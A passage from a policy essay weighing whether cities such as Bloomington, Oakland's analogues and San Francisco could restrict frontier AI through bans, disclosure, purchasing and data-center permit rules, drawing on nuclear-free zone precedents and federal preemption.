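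Investment rules would probably have the least effect. A city pension fund could sell its shares in Google's parent company or in SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June 2026, but another investor would buy them. Indiana cities can make only the investments that state law permits, so Bloomington may have no such shares to sell.

### Transport and notice rules

Transport rules like Hawaii County's ban on radioactive cargo and Oakland's designated truck routes would have nothing to regulate with frontier AI, because a company can offer a new model to everyone in a city without moving anything through its streets.

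A city could still require a developer to provide information, such as notice before it offers a frontier model to residents, or reports of accidents afterwards. These are the local rules Congress seems most likely to displace, because risk transparency and incident reporting are two of the three areas the FRONTIER Act covers. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Companies could also argue that forced disclosure violates their free speech rights, and that reporting separately to thousands of local governments would be a heavy burden.

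Notice rules make more sense for buildings and for the city's own conduct. A city can ask about power, water and backup generators before it issues a permit for a data center. If it owns the electric utility, it can refuse the kind of nondisclosure agreement that kept Seattle's residents from learning where proposed data centers would go. San José publishes an inventory of the AI tools its government uses, with their functions and technical details, according to Liu. New York City's routes for trucks carrying hazardous gas are the best precedent, because a permit question about a generator is just as local.

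### What makes AI harder to ban than weapons

Oakland's ordinance defined a nuclear weapon in physical terms, as a device whose intended explosion comes from reactions of atomic nuclei. People could argue about components, but an expert who examined a bomb could tell whether it met the definition. No comparable inspection could settle whether an AI system met Bloomington's definition of superintelligence.

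A city could use a measurable standard instead. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure a developer can calculate. But some models already in use probably exceed it, so a ban at that level would take away tools residents rely on. It could also miss a more dangerous model trained with fewer operations. A narrower rule would ban less, but nobody could apply it reliably.

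Networks also let people use AI far from where a company develops it. Cambridge could have ended Draper's missile work in the city by closing a laboratory, even if the company had resumed it elsewhere. If a city expelled an AI developer, its residents might still be using the company's next model a month later. The city would have lost jobs and tax revenue without reducing its residents' use of AI or their exposure to an accident.

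### The cities in Oakland's position

Few cities have any frontier AI work to stop. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is closest to Oakland's position. Google is based in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. For computing, the best comparisons are the communities that host the largest data centers, such as Memphis and its Mississippi suburb Southaven, where xAI has built facilities.

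San Francisco would be harder to dismiss than Bloomington if it banned the development of superintelligence. It would also face much richer opponents than the weapons companies that helped defeat the Cambridge referendum, and probably the federal government. The industry's strongest legal argument would be that no other place could replace the area because so many of its researchers live there, an argument that did not apply to nerve agents in Cambridge.

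San Francisco could answer that researchers can move more easily than a naval base, and that the companies already train their models in data centers far from the city. This argument could help in court, because a judge is most likely to tolerate a local ban when the work can continue elsewhere, but in that case the ban would only move the work.

The cities with the most influence over AI developers also have the most to lose by restricting them. San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, ran for governor in 2026 with strong support from technology executives, and told the city council that San José should lead in using AI safely. A Bay Area politician could support disclosure rules without making many enemies, but a development ban would threaten local jobs. Every nuclear-free campaign against an established weapons contractor had failed until Oakland's succeeded.

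Towns with data centers have a different kind of leverage because they may control land, water or electricity, and a company that has built there cannot easily leave. But a city that refused permits only to data centers used for frontier AI would face all the objections to an activity ban. It would do better to set the same limits on noise, pollution and power use for every large data center, although a developer that met them could still train any model it liked.

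### Whether cities should act

The best argument for local action is that a catastrophe would harm a city even if it had left the matter to Congress. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that in June 2026 Congress had stalled on AI legislation while states went ahead. A city council can act within months. Its vote puts the issue before local voters and gives their representatives in Congress a reason to take a position, much as the nuclear freeze resolutions did. Local officials also experience the results of their own rules, so they can learn which contract terms work before a whole state tries them.

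The case against city action is strongest for a ban like Bloomington's. It would not make residents measurably safer, and it could provoke the state legislature to take away powers that cities need for more useful rules. Indiana's law on plastic bags shows how quickly that can happen. States are also better placed to regulate developers, since a company can more easily leave a town than a market the size of California. According to Levy, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad AI bills, even state lawmakers retreated to narrower ones, such as those on children's use of chatbots and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

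These objections are much weaker against a resolution or a purchasing rule. Bloomington's council could require every company that sells software to the city to name the AI models in that software and report serious failures. Although such a rule would not stop a superintelligence, the city could enforce it by withholding payment, without monitoring private computers, and would learn which frontier models its departments already depend on.
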